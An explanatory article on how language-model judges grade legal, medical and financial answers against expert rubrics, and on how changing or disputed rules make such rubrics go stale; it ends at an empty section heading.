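# What makes a professional domain rule-unstable for automated grading

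## How a language model grades professional work against a rubric

Rubric grading scores free-form work against a written list of criteria. Schools and universities have long marked essays this way, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubrics used in AI research back to that practice. AI developers now use rubrics to test language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on legal, medical, financial and tax questions, and increasingly to train them. The grader is usually another language model, called an LLM judge, which reads an answer alongside the rubric and marks which criteria the answer meets.

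Grading against a rubric works when the right verdict on an answer stays fixed, but in many professions it doesn't. A domain is rule-unstable if the right verdict on the same answer varies with conditions the rubric leaves open or with norms that practitioners haven't settled. How much harm this does depends on how the grading is done.

### From criteria to a score

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the assessment. A grader using a holistic rubric, as Chen and colleagues use the term, gives one overall judgement. An analytic rubric has separate scores for several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric has many small yes-or-no items.

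Experts write rubrics for professional work separately for each task, and most of the criteria are atomic, meaning that each checks one thing. Language models grade this work poorly without task-specific criteria. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, describes open models that graded German criminal-law case solutions without a sample solution or rubric and reached correlations near zero. A language-model judge with a generic "correctness" criterion correlated with legal experts at 0.02 to 0.08.

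The procedure for an instance-specific rubric, one that belongs to a single task, runs as follows. An expert writes the task, lists the criteria and gives each a weight. Positive weights go to content that a good answer should have, negative weights to content that it should not have. A model answers the task. The LLM judge then takes the criteria one at a time and marks each as met or not met. Finally a program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the most points an answer could earn:

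score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

Suppose a lawyer writes three criteria for a question about a contract: the answer identifies the governing statute (+10), gives the filing deadline (+5), and recommends a clause that the statute forbids (−8). A model's answer identifies the statute, omits the deadline, and recommends the forbidden clause, so it meets the first and third criteria. It earns 10 − 8 = 2 points out of a possible 15, a score of 0.13.

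Suppose the legislature then amends the statute to permit the clause. If the lawyer drops the third criterion, the same answer scores 10/15, or 0.67. If the criterion stays, the judge will keep scoring the answer 0.13, even though it marks every criterion correctly.

### How experts build such a rubric: PRBench

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) and believes it is the largest public collection of rubrics for law and finance. The company recruited 182 professionals, who wrote questions based on their own practice or on what clients ask them. The lawyers held a JD or its foreign equivalent, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years of experience. A second expert reviewed and edited each question. *PRBench* has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with between 10 and 30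 criteria for each task.

Weights are whole numbers from −10 to +10, excluding zero. An expert first chooses one of six levels of severity, from "critically important" (+8 to +10) down to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10), and then a number within that level, which is meant to make weights more consistent across experts.

Two of the rules for writing criteria matter a good deal for rule-instability. A criterion must be objective, meaning most readers would agree on whether an answer satisfies it. It must also be self-contained, so it has to include everything the judge needs to score the answer.

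One of the published tasks illustrates the second rule. A New Hampshire lawyer's client recorded a police officer on his smartphone and now faces a felony wiretapping charge, and the task is to explain how the lawyer should fight the charge before trial. The rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 decision, as the prevailing law in that federal circuit. It gives 7 points for stating that New Hampshire requires both parties to consent to a recording, and 8 for recognising that the state's supreme court reads the wiretapping statute as requiring a knowing intent to break it. A response loses points for mentioning another case, *State v. Gerring*. A grader can apply these criteria without knowing any New Hampshire law, because they already contain the law as the expert understood it when writing them.

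In the first of two checks on the rubrics, Akyürek and colleagues had experts who had not written a task judge whether each of its criteria was well constructed, accurate and relevant. The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. That rate is high, but if it holds for the whole collection, a second expert would reject about 1,200 criteria.

The second check concerned the marking. Two experts and several LLM judges graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks, criterion by criterion, and the researchers compared the marks using Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how often two graders agree, after a correction for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

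kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance can lower the agreement figure considerably. Two graders who each mark 60% of the criteria as met would agree 52% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). If they agree on 81% of the marks, kappa is 0.29/0.48, or about 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) follows the usual convention, in which values from 0.2 to 0.4 count as "fair" and 0.60 is at the top of the next band, "moderate".

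The LLM judges GPT-4.1 and o4-mini reached average kappas of 0.605 and 0.603 with the experts, while the two experts reached 0.589 with each other. A third judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored lower, at 0.535. The better judges therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, which is the main argument for using them to grade. This agreement supports using them to apply the criteria, but it does not prove that the norm behind a criterion is settled.

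Graders also agree far more when they have the official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, two of the researchers marked a model's answers as correct or incorrect using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. Their kappa was 0.88, and the task required no specialised legal expertise. The comparison with PRBench is loose, since giving an answer one overall verdict differs from marking it against 17 criteria.

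### From a score to a reward

Developers can also use the same score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward function turns each answer into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can compare the result with the known solution or run the code against test cases. No such test exists for advice on a merger or a treatment plan. For such work, developers have traditionally used human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they would choose. This requires many comparisons, and the second model tends to rely on superficial features such as length.

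*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model with rubric scores as the reward. The training data included about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. A language model wrote a rubric for each prompt, based on a reference answer. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, produced 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubric. The training algorithm then compared the 16 scores and adjusted the model to favour the answers that scored higher. One pass through the medical prompts alone would require grading about 320,000 answers, which explains why no human evaluator does it.

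Gunjal and colleagues use a slightly different formula from PRBench's. They phrase mistakes positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so every weight is positive, and divide by the sum of all weights. In the contract example, the third criterion would become "does not recommend the clause", worth +8, and the answer would score 10/23, or 0.43, compared with 0.13 under PRBench's formula. Another answer that also identifies the statute but doesn't mention the clause would score 18/23, or 0.78. Training on this rubric therefore pushes the model towards saying nothing about the clause. Once the law permits the clause and the lawyer drops the criterion, both answers score 0.67 and training no longer has this effect. If the lawyer forgets to drop it, the model keeps learning to withhold lawful advice.

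Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version with no fixed sum, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Part of the HealthBench gain may come from practice at that kind of test, since HealthBench also uses an LLM judge and rubrics. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem.

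Large developers also use this approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company used rubric-guided training data and had the model grade answers while it was being trained, so it learned to answer and to judge at the same time.

### How much the grading leans on a reference answer

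Writing a rubric requires having an answer in mind. One medical prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards* asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and an essential criterion is that the response recommend about the same amount. When Gunjal and colleagues had the rubrics written without reference answers, the trained model's HealthBench score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%.

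Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this dependence on the judge's side. The material is narrower than the title suggests. It consists of open-ended questions from Taiwanese national entrance examinations, in school subjects such as mathematics, geography, civics and Chinese, and includes no professional work. Lin uses "rubric" more broadly than usual, to cover the official answer as well as the criteria and their scoring levels, which made it possible to remove the parts one at a time (an ablation). Six judge configurations from two families of cheaper models graded the same answers to twelve questions under three conditions.

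The measure was the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Kappa suits yes-or-no marks; the ICC suits scores on a scale, and it expresses how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = (variance between answers) ÷ (variance between answers + variance between judges + leftover variance)

A value of 1 means the judges are interchangeable, and a value of 0 means the score depends on who graded the answer and not at all on its content.

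The ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and essentially the same, 0.888, with the criteria and levels removed and only the official answer left. Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC to 0.628 and raised scores by an average of 7.4 percentage points. On the mathematics question and one of the civics questions, where a judge can work out the solution itself, the judges still told good and bad answers apart as well as before. On questions that a judge can only check against the official answer, the spread between answers shrank to about a third.

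This one experiment is limited evidence because it used only twelve questions, and the examiners publish no official answer for three of them, all writing tasks. No human marked the answers either, so the ICC shows that the judges agreed with one another but not that they were right.

Other studies mostly agree, with one important exception. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared machine grades with human ones on the papers of 570 computer-science students. Removing the reference solution raised the average error from 3.34 to 4.13 points, while removing the breakdown of the rubric left it almost unchanged at 3.22. When a stronger model graded 100 of those students, removing the reference solution again increased the error, removing the grading guidelines did nearly as much harm, and removing the breakdown made little difference. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and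 Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar pattern in law, using essays from the Thai bar exam. Agreement among three LLM judges fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. Agreement among the human examiners, who had both, was only 0.36.

German law exams are the exception. In *GradeLegal* (2026), the rubric improved agreement with human graders more than the sample solution did. Agreement was measured with a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more than small ones. In public law, it rose from 0.113 with a generic prompt to 0.423 with the solution and 0.709 with the rubric. Criminal law showed the same order, but the scores were much lower (0.067, 0.205 and 0.270). Giving the model both the solution and the rubric produced the best results. Lin's finding that criteria are redundant once the judge has the answer key therefore does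 not apply to legal work without qualification.

The two results can be reconciled. A PRBench criterion that requires *Glik v. Cunniffe* already contains part of the official answer, and removing a separate model answer would not remove that part. In nearly every study, grading seems to suffer when the judge has no fixed standard at all and must solve the problem before grading the response. *No Free Labels* (2025), which includes a new set of business and finance questions, warns that such judges are unreliable on the hardest questions.

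Grading against a fixed standard also has drawbacks. According to *SoK*, one judge that graded legal answers against a reference solution disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results that the writer had reached by different reasoning. Using more than one reference can help. In *MORQA* (2025), a study of open-ended medical questions, a judge given several expert answers generally correlated better with human ratings than a judge given one, by 5 to 10 percentage points. But the judge still grades by closeness to answers that experts wrote beforehand. Closeness is a good proxy for quality only as long as those answers are right for the case at hand.

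## What it means for a domain to be rule-unstable

Whether an answer that experts wrote beforehand is right for the case at hand depends partly on facts that appear nowhere in the answer. A tenant asks how much notice she must give before leaving her flat, and a model replies that one month is enough. Nobody can mark that reply from its text alone. The grader needs to know when and where she rents, what her lease provides, what she hopes to achieve, and which rule turns those facts into a notice period. As a formula:

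right verdict = f(answer, conditions, norm)

The conditions are facts outside the answer, namely a date, a place, the circumstances of the case and the client's aim. The norm is the rule or professional standard that determines what counts as a good answer under those conditions. Whoever writes a rubric has to make assumptions about both before any grading starts, so a judge applying it computes something slightly different:

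rubric verdict = f(answer, conditions the author assumed, norm the author assumed)

The two verdicts agree when the assumptions fit the case or when the misfit doesn't change the mark. A domain is rule-unstable to the extent that varying conditions or an unsettled norm make the verdicts differ. A condition doesn't add to this instability if the task specifies it. For example, the PRBench wiretapping task names New Hampshire, so other states' requirements don't affect its rubric.

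The two verdicts can differ for five reasons. Regulation changes, so a reply that was correct last year may be wrong once the legislature lengthens the notice period. Rules also differ by jurisdiction, and one month's notice may be legal in one state but too short in another. Practitioners dispute the norm, as when lawyers disagree about whether an email counts as written notice and no court has decided. Best practice depends on circumstances, so a month's notice may suit a rolling tenancy but be useless to someone with six months left on a fixed term. Finally, clients want different things, and a tenant who needs a good reference from her landlord may do better to give more notice than the law requires.

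Common definitions of a rubric don't account for rule instability. Chen and colleagues require a rubric to be explicit, structured, divisible into independent units and verifiable, but a rubric based on a repealed statute can meet all four requirements. They also include a class of criteria taken from outside knowledge, such as statutes and financial guidelines, and describe the sources behind it as consistent across tasks, which is not true in a rule-unstable domain.

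### Rules, standards and open texture

Like rubric authors, lawmakers can decide a question in advance or leave it to whoever judges the case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls a law a rule if its content is set before people act, and a standard if an adjudicator sets its content afterwards, when applying it. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, since each driver has to guess what "excessive" means and each court has to decide.

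Rules are worth writing when the same situation recurs often, because the drafting effort is spread over many uses. In grading, if a lawyer needs ten hours to write a rubric and half an hour to grade one answer without it, the rubric saves time from the twenty-first answer onwards, ignoring the small cost of running the LLM judge. Training runs grade hundreds of thousands of answers, so a rubric used there saves far more time than it takes to write. Instability reduces this saving because the lawyer has to spend more time drafting after every amendment to the law. A rubric that goes out of date after fifteen answers takes more time to write than it saves.

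A yes-or-no criterion can be either a rule or a standard in Kaplow's sense. "The response gives the 60-day deadline" is a rule because its content is fixed before grading, while "The response recommends a reasonable notice period" is a standard because the LLM judge decides what is reasonable while grading. A detailed criterion can also be a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when it gets that level of detail. If a criterion lists twelve factors for a fair settlement but the judge has to weigh them afresh for every answer, what counts as fair is still decided during grading.

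Kaplow's analysis concerns cost, but the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that there is also a limit on how much anyone can settle in advance. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. General words have a core of standard cases and a surrounding "penumbra" of doubtful ones.

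Hart developed the idea under the name "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. He borrowed the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had used it for the possibility of vagueness in ordinary concepts. Hart argued that law has to address classes of people and acts, since nobody could issue separate instructions to each individual. The people who write such general rules don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and they have only partly decided their own aims. Someone who bans vehicles to keep the park quiet has not yet considered a child's electric toy car, and so has not decided how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. When a child brings one to the park, an official has to make that choice for the first time.

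Bix (1991) explains in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart considered open texture an advantage, because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in situations its writers couldn't foresee. A rubric loses much of this advantage if the judge is told to apply each criterion as written.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's wording settles even the core cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked about a working army truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule against vehicles hardly seems aimed at it. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another arrives with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the law applies to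 the first man but not to the second, who is the kind of person it was meant to stop. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, summarizes Fuller's position as the claim that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

Rubrics have the same problem on a small scale. The PRBench wiretapping rubric deducts points for mentioning *State v. Gerring*. If the judge read this criterion literally, an answer that mentions the case to warn the lawyer against relying on it would also lose those points. A rubric author who foresees this can write "relies on" instead of "mentions", so Fuller's objection doesn't rule out rubrics altogether. But authors can only write in the exceptions they think of.

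### Three tests for whether a rubric can absorb a source

A rubric absorbs a source of instability when a judge applying it reaches the right verdict despite that source. The three tests below draw on Kaplow and Hart, but they are this reference's own synthesis, not an established method.

1. The grader knows the condition when grading the answer. The author need not have known it when writing the rubric. A criterion such as "if the lease has a fixed term, the response says that notice will not end it early" works for either kind of lease, provided the judge can find out which kind the tenant has. If the judge can't, more information is needed. The task can state the missing fact, or the rubric can reward an answer for asking about it.

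2. Someone with authority has settled what follows from the condition. This may be a legislature, a court or a professional body, and for the client's aims it is the client. If nobody has settled the matter, a more detailed rubric only writes down its author's side of the dispute. The grader then needs a ruling or, if no ruling is coming, a range of defensible answers, meaning answers that competent practitioners accept as tenable even if they would choose differently.

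3. An author can write what follows as a criterion before seeing the answer. This fails when an answer takes a route that nobody anticipated, or when its quality depends on how well its parts work together. Someone then has to judge the answer itself.

The tests help because each kind of failure needs its own remedy. Asking the tenant more questions won't settle whether an email counts as written notice, and a court ruling on emails won't help a grader who doesn't know which state she lives in. A single source can also fail different tests in different cases. If the tenant never mentions that she needs a reference, her aim fails the first test. Once she does, the grader knows her aim and she has the authority to set it, but it may still be hard to specify in advance what a tactful letter to this landlord would look like.

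Kaplow's point about recurrence qualifies the third test. Many possible criteria are not worth writing for a situation that will arise only once. A firm that grades three answers to an unusual question may sensibly leave the rubric incomplete and ask a specialist to read all three, even though a patient author could have covered everything.

### Difficulty, noise, bad drafting and unwritten skill

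Several other problems that make automated grading go wrong are easy to mistake for instability. One is difficulty. In *Position*, a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) wrote a multiple-choice question based on the published case of a 28-year-old woman with repeated pancreatitis. The drug ivacaftor resolved her illness, and the correct option was "effective, with low certainty". They then ran the two automated correctness checks that another team had used to validate medical questions, with the official US drug label as the reference. Google's Gemini models approved the wrong option, "ineffective", but chose correctly when the researchers also gave them the published case report.

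On the evidence then published, the question had one right answer for this patient in both runs, and the models needed only a better source to find it. Stronger models and better references are likely to close gaps of this kind. The example is less clear-cut than arithmetic, however. The researchers concede that their cases involve a fair amount of scientific uncertainty, and new trials could change what "low certainty" ought to be.

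Graders are also inconsistent, though the evidence for this is harder to interpret. Kaul and Khurshid re-examined the data that HealthBench's developers had used to compare GPT-4.1's marks with clinicians' marks. In 5,105 of those examples, two clinicians had each marked whether an answer was free of factual errors. They disagreed on 1,258, or about 25%. Some of that must be carelessness or tiredness, and some may be real disagreement about medicine, but two marks per answer aren't enough to distinguish them.

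Adding graders would help to separate random grading errors from real disagreement within the profession. If each grader errs at random 20% of the time, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time, and a larger panel is right more often. If instead 60% of the profession holds one view and 40% another, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely. Asking the same people to grade again a few weeks later would also help, because careless graders are more likely to change their marks than graders who hold a settled view.

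Agreement figures can't show who is right, either. GPT-4.1's mark matched both clinicians' marks in 3,380 of the 5,105 examples. Kaul and Khurshid point out that, given these marks, GPT-4.1 could have been right every time or only 66.2% of the time, because HealthBench has no record of the truth apart from clinicians' opinions.

Bad drafting is the easiest of these problems to repair. Physicians reviewed the adapted criteria for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan. Of the 67 items flagged in the review, roughly a third had defects carried over from the original, including unfinished text, duplicates and contradictions. In one task, a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screenings to have. Two criteria worth 7 points each reward listing screenings for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice, while four others penalise straying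 from the question. No answer can do well on all six, but the conflict comes from careless drafting, and an editor could fix it quickly.

In the same review, the reviewers also questioned the medical evidence for two clearly worded criteria, a problem that editing can't fix. Both criteria come from one rubric, which gives 5 points for listing low calcium, magnesium or potassium among the causes of leg cramps and deducts 7 over applying cold. Both stayed in the rubric with notes attached.

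Finally, some expertise is hard to write down. Experienced practitioners may all recognise a weak argument or a seriously ill patient without being able to list what they noticed. Doctors acquire much of this skill in residency, where they see what happens to patients after treatment. Such skill fails the third test, so it requires human evaluators, as some forms of instability do. The correct verdict does not change, though. If experts reliably prefer the same one of two answers, a developer can train a judge to imitate their choices, and the judge will still be right next year. A judge trained this way on rule-unstable work would learn the rules that applied when the experts made their choices.

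### How much of a domain is unstable

Few domains are entirely unstable. Kaul and Khurshid provide the most direct count available, for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations started by medical professionals. Clinicians wrote 1,135 criteria for grading the answers. Kaul and Khurshid set aside 150 about non-medical matters, such as formatting or whether the answer asks for missing context, and checked whether each of the other 985 had support in a clinical guideline or a similar authoritative document.

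| Result of the tracing | Criteria | Share of the 985 |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the guideline supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline has nothing on the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline reports a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 | 0.9% |

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did most of the tracing. After checking by hand, Kaul and Khurshid assume an error rate of at most 3%, so they claim only that about 86% of the clinical criteria have support. An error of that size barely affects the first row. But 3% of 985 is about 30 criteria, slightly more than the third row's total, so the smaller counts are rough.

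The rows also mean different things for grading. The nine criteria in the last row fail the second test outright, because the recognised authority reports that the matter is open. On the 28 contradicted criteria, the clinicians may have been mistaken, or they may have known of evidence newer than the guideline. A guideline's silence shows little by itself, because guidelines often omit what every doctor knows. It would therefore be wrong to add up the last three rows and call 10.6% of the criteria unstable.

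The 881 supported criteria are not all reliable either. Expert committees write guidelines slowly and seldom revise them, so a supporting passage may be out of date. Guidelines also don't bind doctors. In American negligence law, as Kaul and Khurshid describe it, following a guideline may protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice. A guideline passage therefore shows that an answer is defensible, but it doesn't justify a rubric that penalises every other answer.

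In one of their cases, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet. OpenEvidence, a service that answers medical questions from guidelines and other authoritative documents, recommended increasing her diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. Her physician recognised the swelling as a side effect of another drug she was taking, reduced the diuretic, and treated her successfully. A criterion copied from the guideline could have penalised the plan that worked. A clinician who knew the case could have written a better criterion beforehand, so the third test was no obstacle here.

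Practice also looks less settled than the rubrics do. Kaul and Khurshid cite large studies in which only about 55 to 60% of actual care followed guidelines. This is loose evidence, because some departures from guidelines are simply poor care. But they also cite a study suggesting that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which is hard to explain by ignorance. They suspect that clinicians asked to write criteria fall back on official documents and leave out part of what they know.

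At the stable end, HealthBench has a subset called HealthBench-Consensus, limited to criteria that its physicians strongly agreed were relevant to the conversation. These cover behaviour such as sending an emergency to hospital, responding appropriately under uncertainty and avoiding unsafe advice. *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of grading for personal health assistants, used the subset for reinforcement learning on the grounds that such criteria are unambiguous and give a consistent reward. The subset is a sensible place to start training, but that claim is somewhat too strong because, as Kaul and Khurshid note, there was no such consensus on whether a particular answer met a criterion. A developer who trains only on the agreed criteria also gets no signal on the questions where doctors differ.

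## Rules that change over time

The rule behind a criterion can change in three ways. A legislature may amend a law, a court may reinterpret it, or a professional body may revise its guidance. These changes differ in how much warning a rubric author gets and which cases they affect.

### Amended text

An amendment is usually easy to find, because the legislature publishes the new wording and the date it takes effect. But that date can also change. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applicants or assessing credit. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A lawyer writing a rubric in 2025 might include the criterion "the response tells the employer that the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026", which would be correct at the time. But on 24 July 2026 the EU published an amendment that, as the National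 Law Review reports, moved the start to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July, making the criterion wrong six days before the duties were originally due to start.

The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the need for changes to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A rubric author who planned to review the criterion when the duties began would have been too late.

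### New interpretation of unchanged text

Court rulings can change what a rule means with less warning. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. A lawyer could once have argued that a company that only calculates a credit score makes no such decision, because the bank makes it. According to *SoK*, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the score counts as such a decision when the bank draws strongly on it. The GDPR's wording did not change, but a grading criterion based on the lawyer's argument would now reward a wrong answer.

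A ruling of this kind often applies further back in time than an amendment does. Courts usually treat their interpretation as what the text meant all along, so it can govern events before the ruling. The statute's wording and date do not change, so a program that compares versions of the statute would not detect the ruling's effect.

### Revised professional guidance

*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) measured how long 1,182 medical recommendations lasted before they were updated or withdrawn. The recommendations were published by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England. All of them came from "living" guidelines, for which NICE staff searched for new evidence every week and updated single recommendations when needed. A recommendation that still stood when the study ended in August 2022 was counted as having lasted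 at least until then.

The median lifespan of a recommendation was 739 days. It was 335 days for recommendations about drugs and 775 days for those about other treatments. Recommendations based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on the committee's consensus. The criteria with the best evidence in a medical rubric may therefore need the most frequent checks, because a new trial can overturn them.

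A quarter of the drug recommendations lasted no more than 161 days. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, each taken from a different drug recommendation. If the recommendations change independently, the chance that all four are still current after 161 days is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. In practice, one large trial may change several recommendations at once, so fewer rubrics would be affected, but each affected rubric would have more outdated criteria.

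These figures come from a pandemic, when evidence changed unusually fast. They also include recommendations that NICE merged into another guideline, and some whose wording stayed the same after a new review of the evidence, so a criterion can still be correct after its source is updated. Ordinary guidelines last longer. McFarlane and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a median lifespan of 60 months for NICE's clinical guidelines. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reports that Shekelle and colleagues reviewed 17 guidelines from a US health agency and estimated that about half were outdated after 5.8 years. They recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

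A guideline's age only roughly indicates how current its recommendations are. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* notes that some recommendations in a guideline can be invalid while others remain current, and gives the example of a heart failure guideline with 37 separate recommendations. This matters for automated grading at scale. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from guidelines and had an LLM judge grade whether models followed them in conversation. To reflect current practice, they kept only guidelines published from 2015 onwards, which still allows sources twice as old as the median lifespan of a NICE guideline. Clinicians who checked the extracted information found nearly all of it correct, but a correctly extracted recommendation can still be out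 of date.

### The date that decides the verdict

An old rule often still governs some cases after a new one takes effect, so replacing every old rule with the current one would not solve the problem. In American tax law, a business normally deducts the cost of equipment over several years, but "bonus depreciation" lets it deduct a large share in the first year. The 2017 tax law set a rate that fell year by year, and for most property placed in service (ready for use) in 2025 it was 40%. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, ended this decline and restored a rate of 100% for property acquired after 19 January 2025 (IRS, 2026). The 40% rate still applies to most property that was acquired earlier and placed in service in 2025.

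Take a company whose tax year is the calendar year. It buys an ordinary machine for $100,000 and places it in service in 2025.

| Machine acquired | Company's choice | First-year bonus deduction |
|---|---|---|
| On or before 19 January 2025 | Standard rate | $40,000 |
| After 19 January 2025 | Standard rate | $100,000 |
| After 19 January 2025 | Elects the lower rate | $40,000 |

In the first row, the company deducts the other $60,000 under the ordinary depreciation rules. The last row exists because the new law lets taxpayers choose 40% for property placed in service during their first tax year ending after 19 January 2025. An answer that correctly applies the company's choice would therefore lose marks under a rubric that requires $100,000 for every later purchase.

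An accountant who grades an answer in October 2026 must still require $40,000 for a machine that the company acquired in December 2024, because the rate depends on the acquisition date, not the grading date. The date of the advice can matter too. An adviser who told a company in May 2025 that its February purchase qualified for 40% would have been right, but the same advice would have been wrong in August, because Congress had since passed a law that applied retroactively from January.

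Finding the date that determines which rule applies can take legal knowledge. For a sound recording, which the new law added to the list of eligible property, the IRS treats the day principal recording begins as the acquisition date, so a record label's adviser needs more than the release date.

### TALD-Bench: choosing between old and new law

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out which version of a law governs a case. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced several older statutes, including the Contract Law and the Property Law. The law in force when events took place generally still governs them, so a court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may have to apply a statute that the Code replaced.

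Their benchmark, TALD-Bench, contains 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims and has to name the provisions that apply. The researchers removed the court's reasoning and used the provisions it had cited as the correct answer. The score is:

score = (provisions named in the right version) ÷ (all provisions named by the model or the court)

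If the court applied the old version of three provisions, and the model names all three but gives the new version of one, the score is 2/3. Adding an irrelevant provision lowers the score to 2/4. A low score can therefore result from missing or irrelevant provisions as well as from the wrong version.

Huang and colleagues drew 100 cases of each kind at a time and repeated this four times, because running every model on every case would have cost too much. All nine models in the main test scored above 0.70 on cases governed by the new law and below 0.25 on those governed by the old law. GPT-5.4 had the highest old-law score, at 0.237. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.820 on new-law cases and 0.014 on old-law ones. Citing the Code where an older statute governed accounted for 69% to 94% of each model's errors, after weighting for the number of provisions in a case. The opposite mistake accounted for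 no more than 14%.

Ignorance of the law doesn't explain this well. In a separate 50-question quiz, the models read a provision and had to say whether it came from the Code or the older statute. They scored between 0.88 and 1.00, against 0.50 for guessing. They also scored above 0.80 on 16 questions about the rules for choosing between old and new law, though that quiz is small and each question stated the relevant timing in a sentence, whereas in a real judgment the timing is harder to find among other facts. Still, most of the models could answer the separate questions but failed to use the same knowledge on a case.

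The researchers then added hints to the instructions. The weak hint was only a reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively. The strong hint added a short summary of the rules. Gains on old-law cases varied widely:

| Model and setting | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
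| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.148 | 0.330 | 0.323 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-30B, without thinking | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

The smallest model in the table started with the best score and got worse with each hint. The largest gains mostly came from models that reason at length before answering. Without hints, scores on general reasoning tests barely correlated with old-law scores (rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.19). With the strong hint, the correlations rose to between 0.46 and 0.76. Huang and colleagues conclude that models settle on the newer law by default and that a reminder makes them reconsider. This fits the results from four models that they ran on their own machines. With hints, these models became less certain of their next word at points in their reasoning where it mattered which version of the law applied. The researchers acknowledge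 that this measure can't show whether a model weighed the alternatives.

The hint experiment used only old-law cases, so it did not test whether hints also lead a model to apply repealed statutes where the Code governs. Results for newer models, which received no hints, suggest that this is a real risk. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to medium effort, its score rose from 0.124 to 0.410 on old-law cases but fell from 0.788 to 0.682 on new-law cases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker general preference for new law. Every newer model in the study still did better on new-law cases than on old-law cases.

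### From answering to judging

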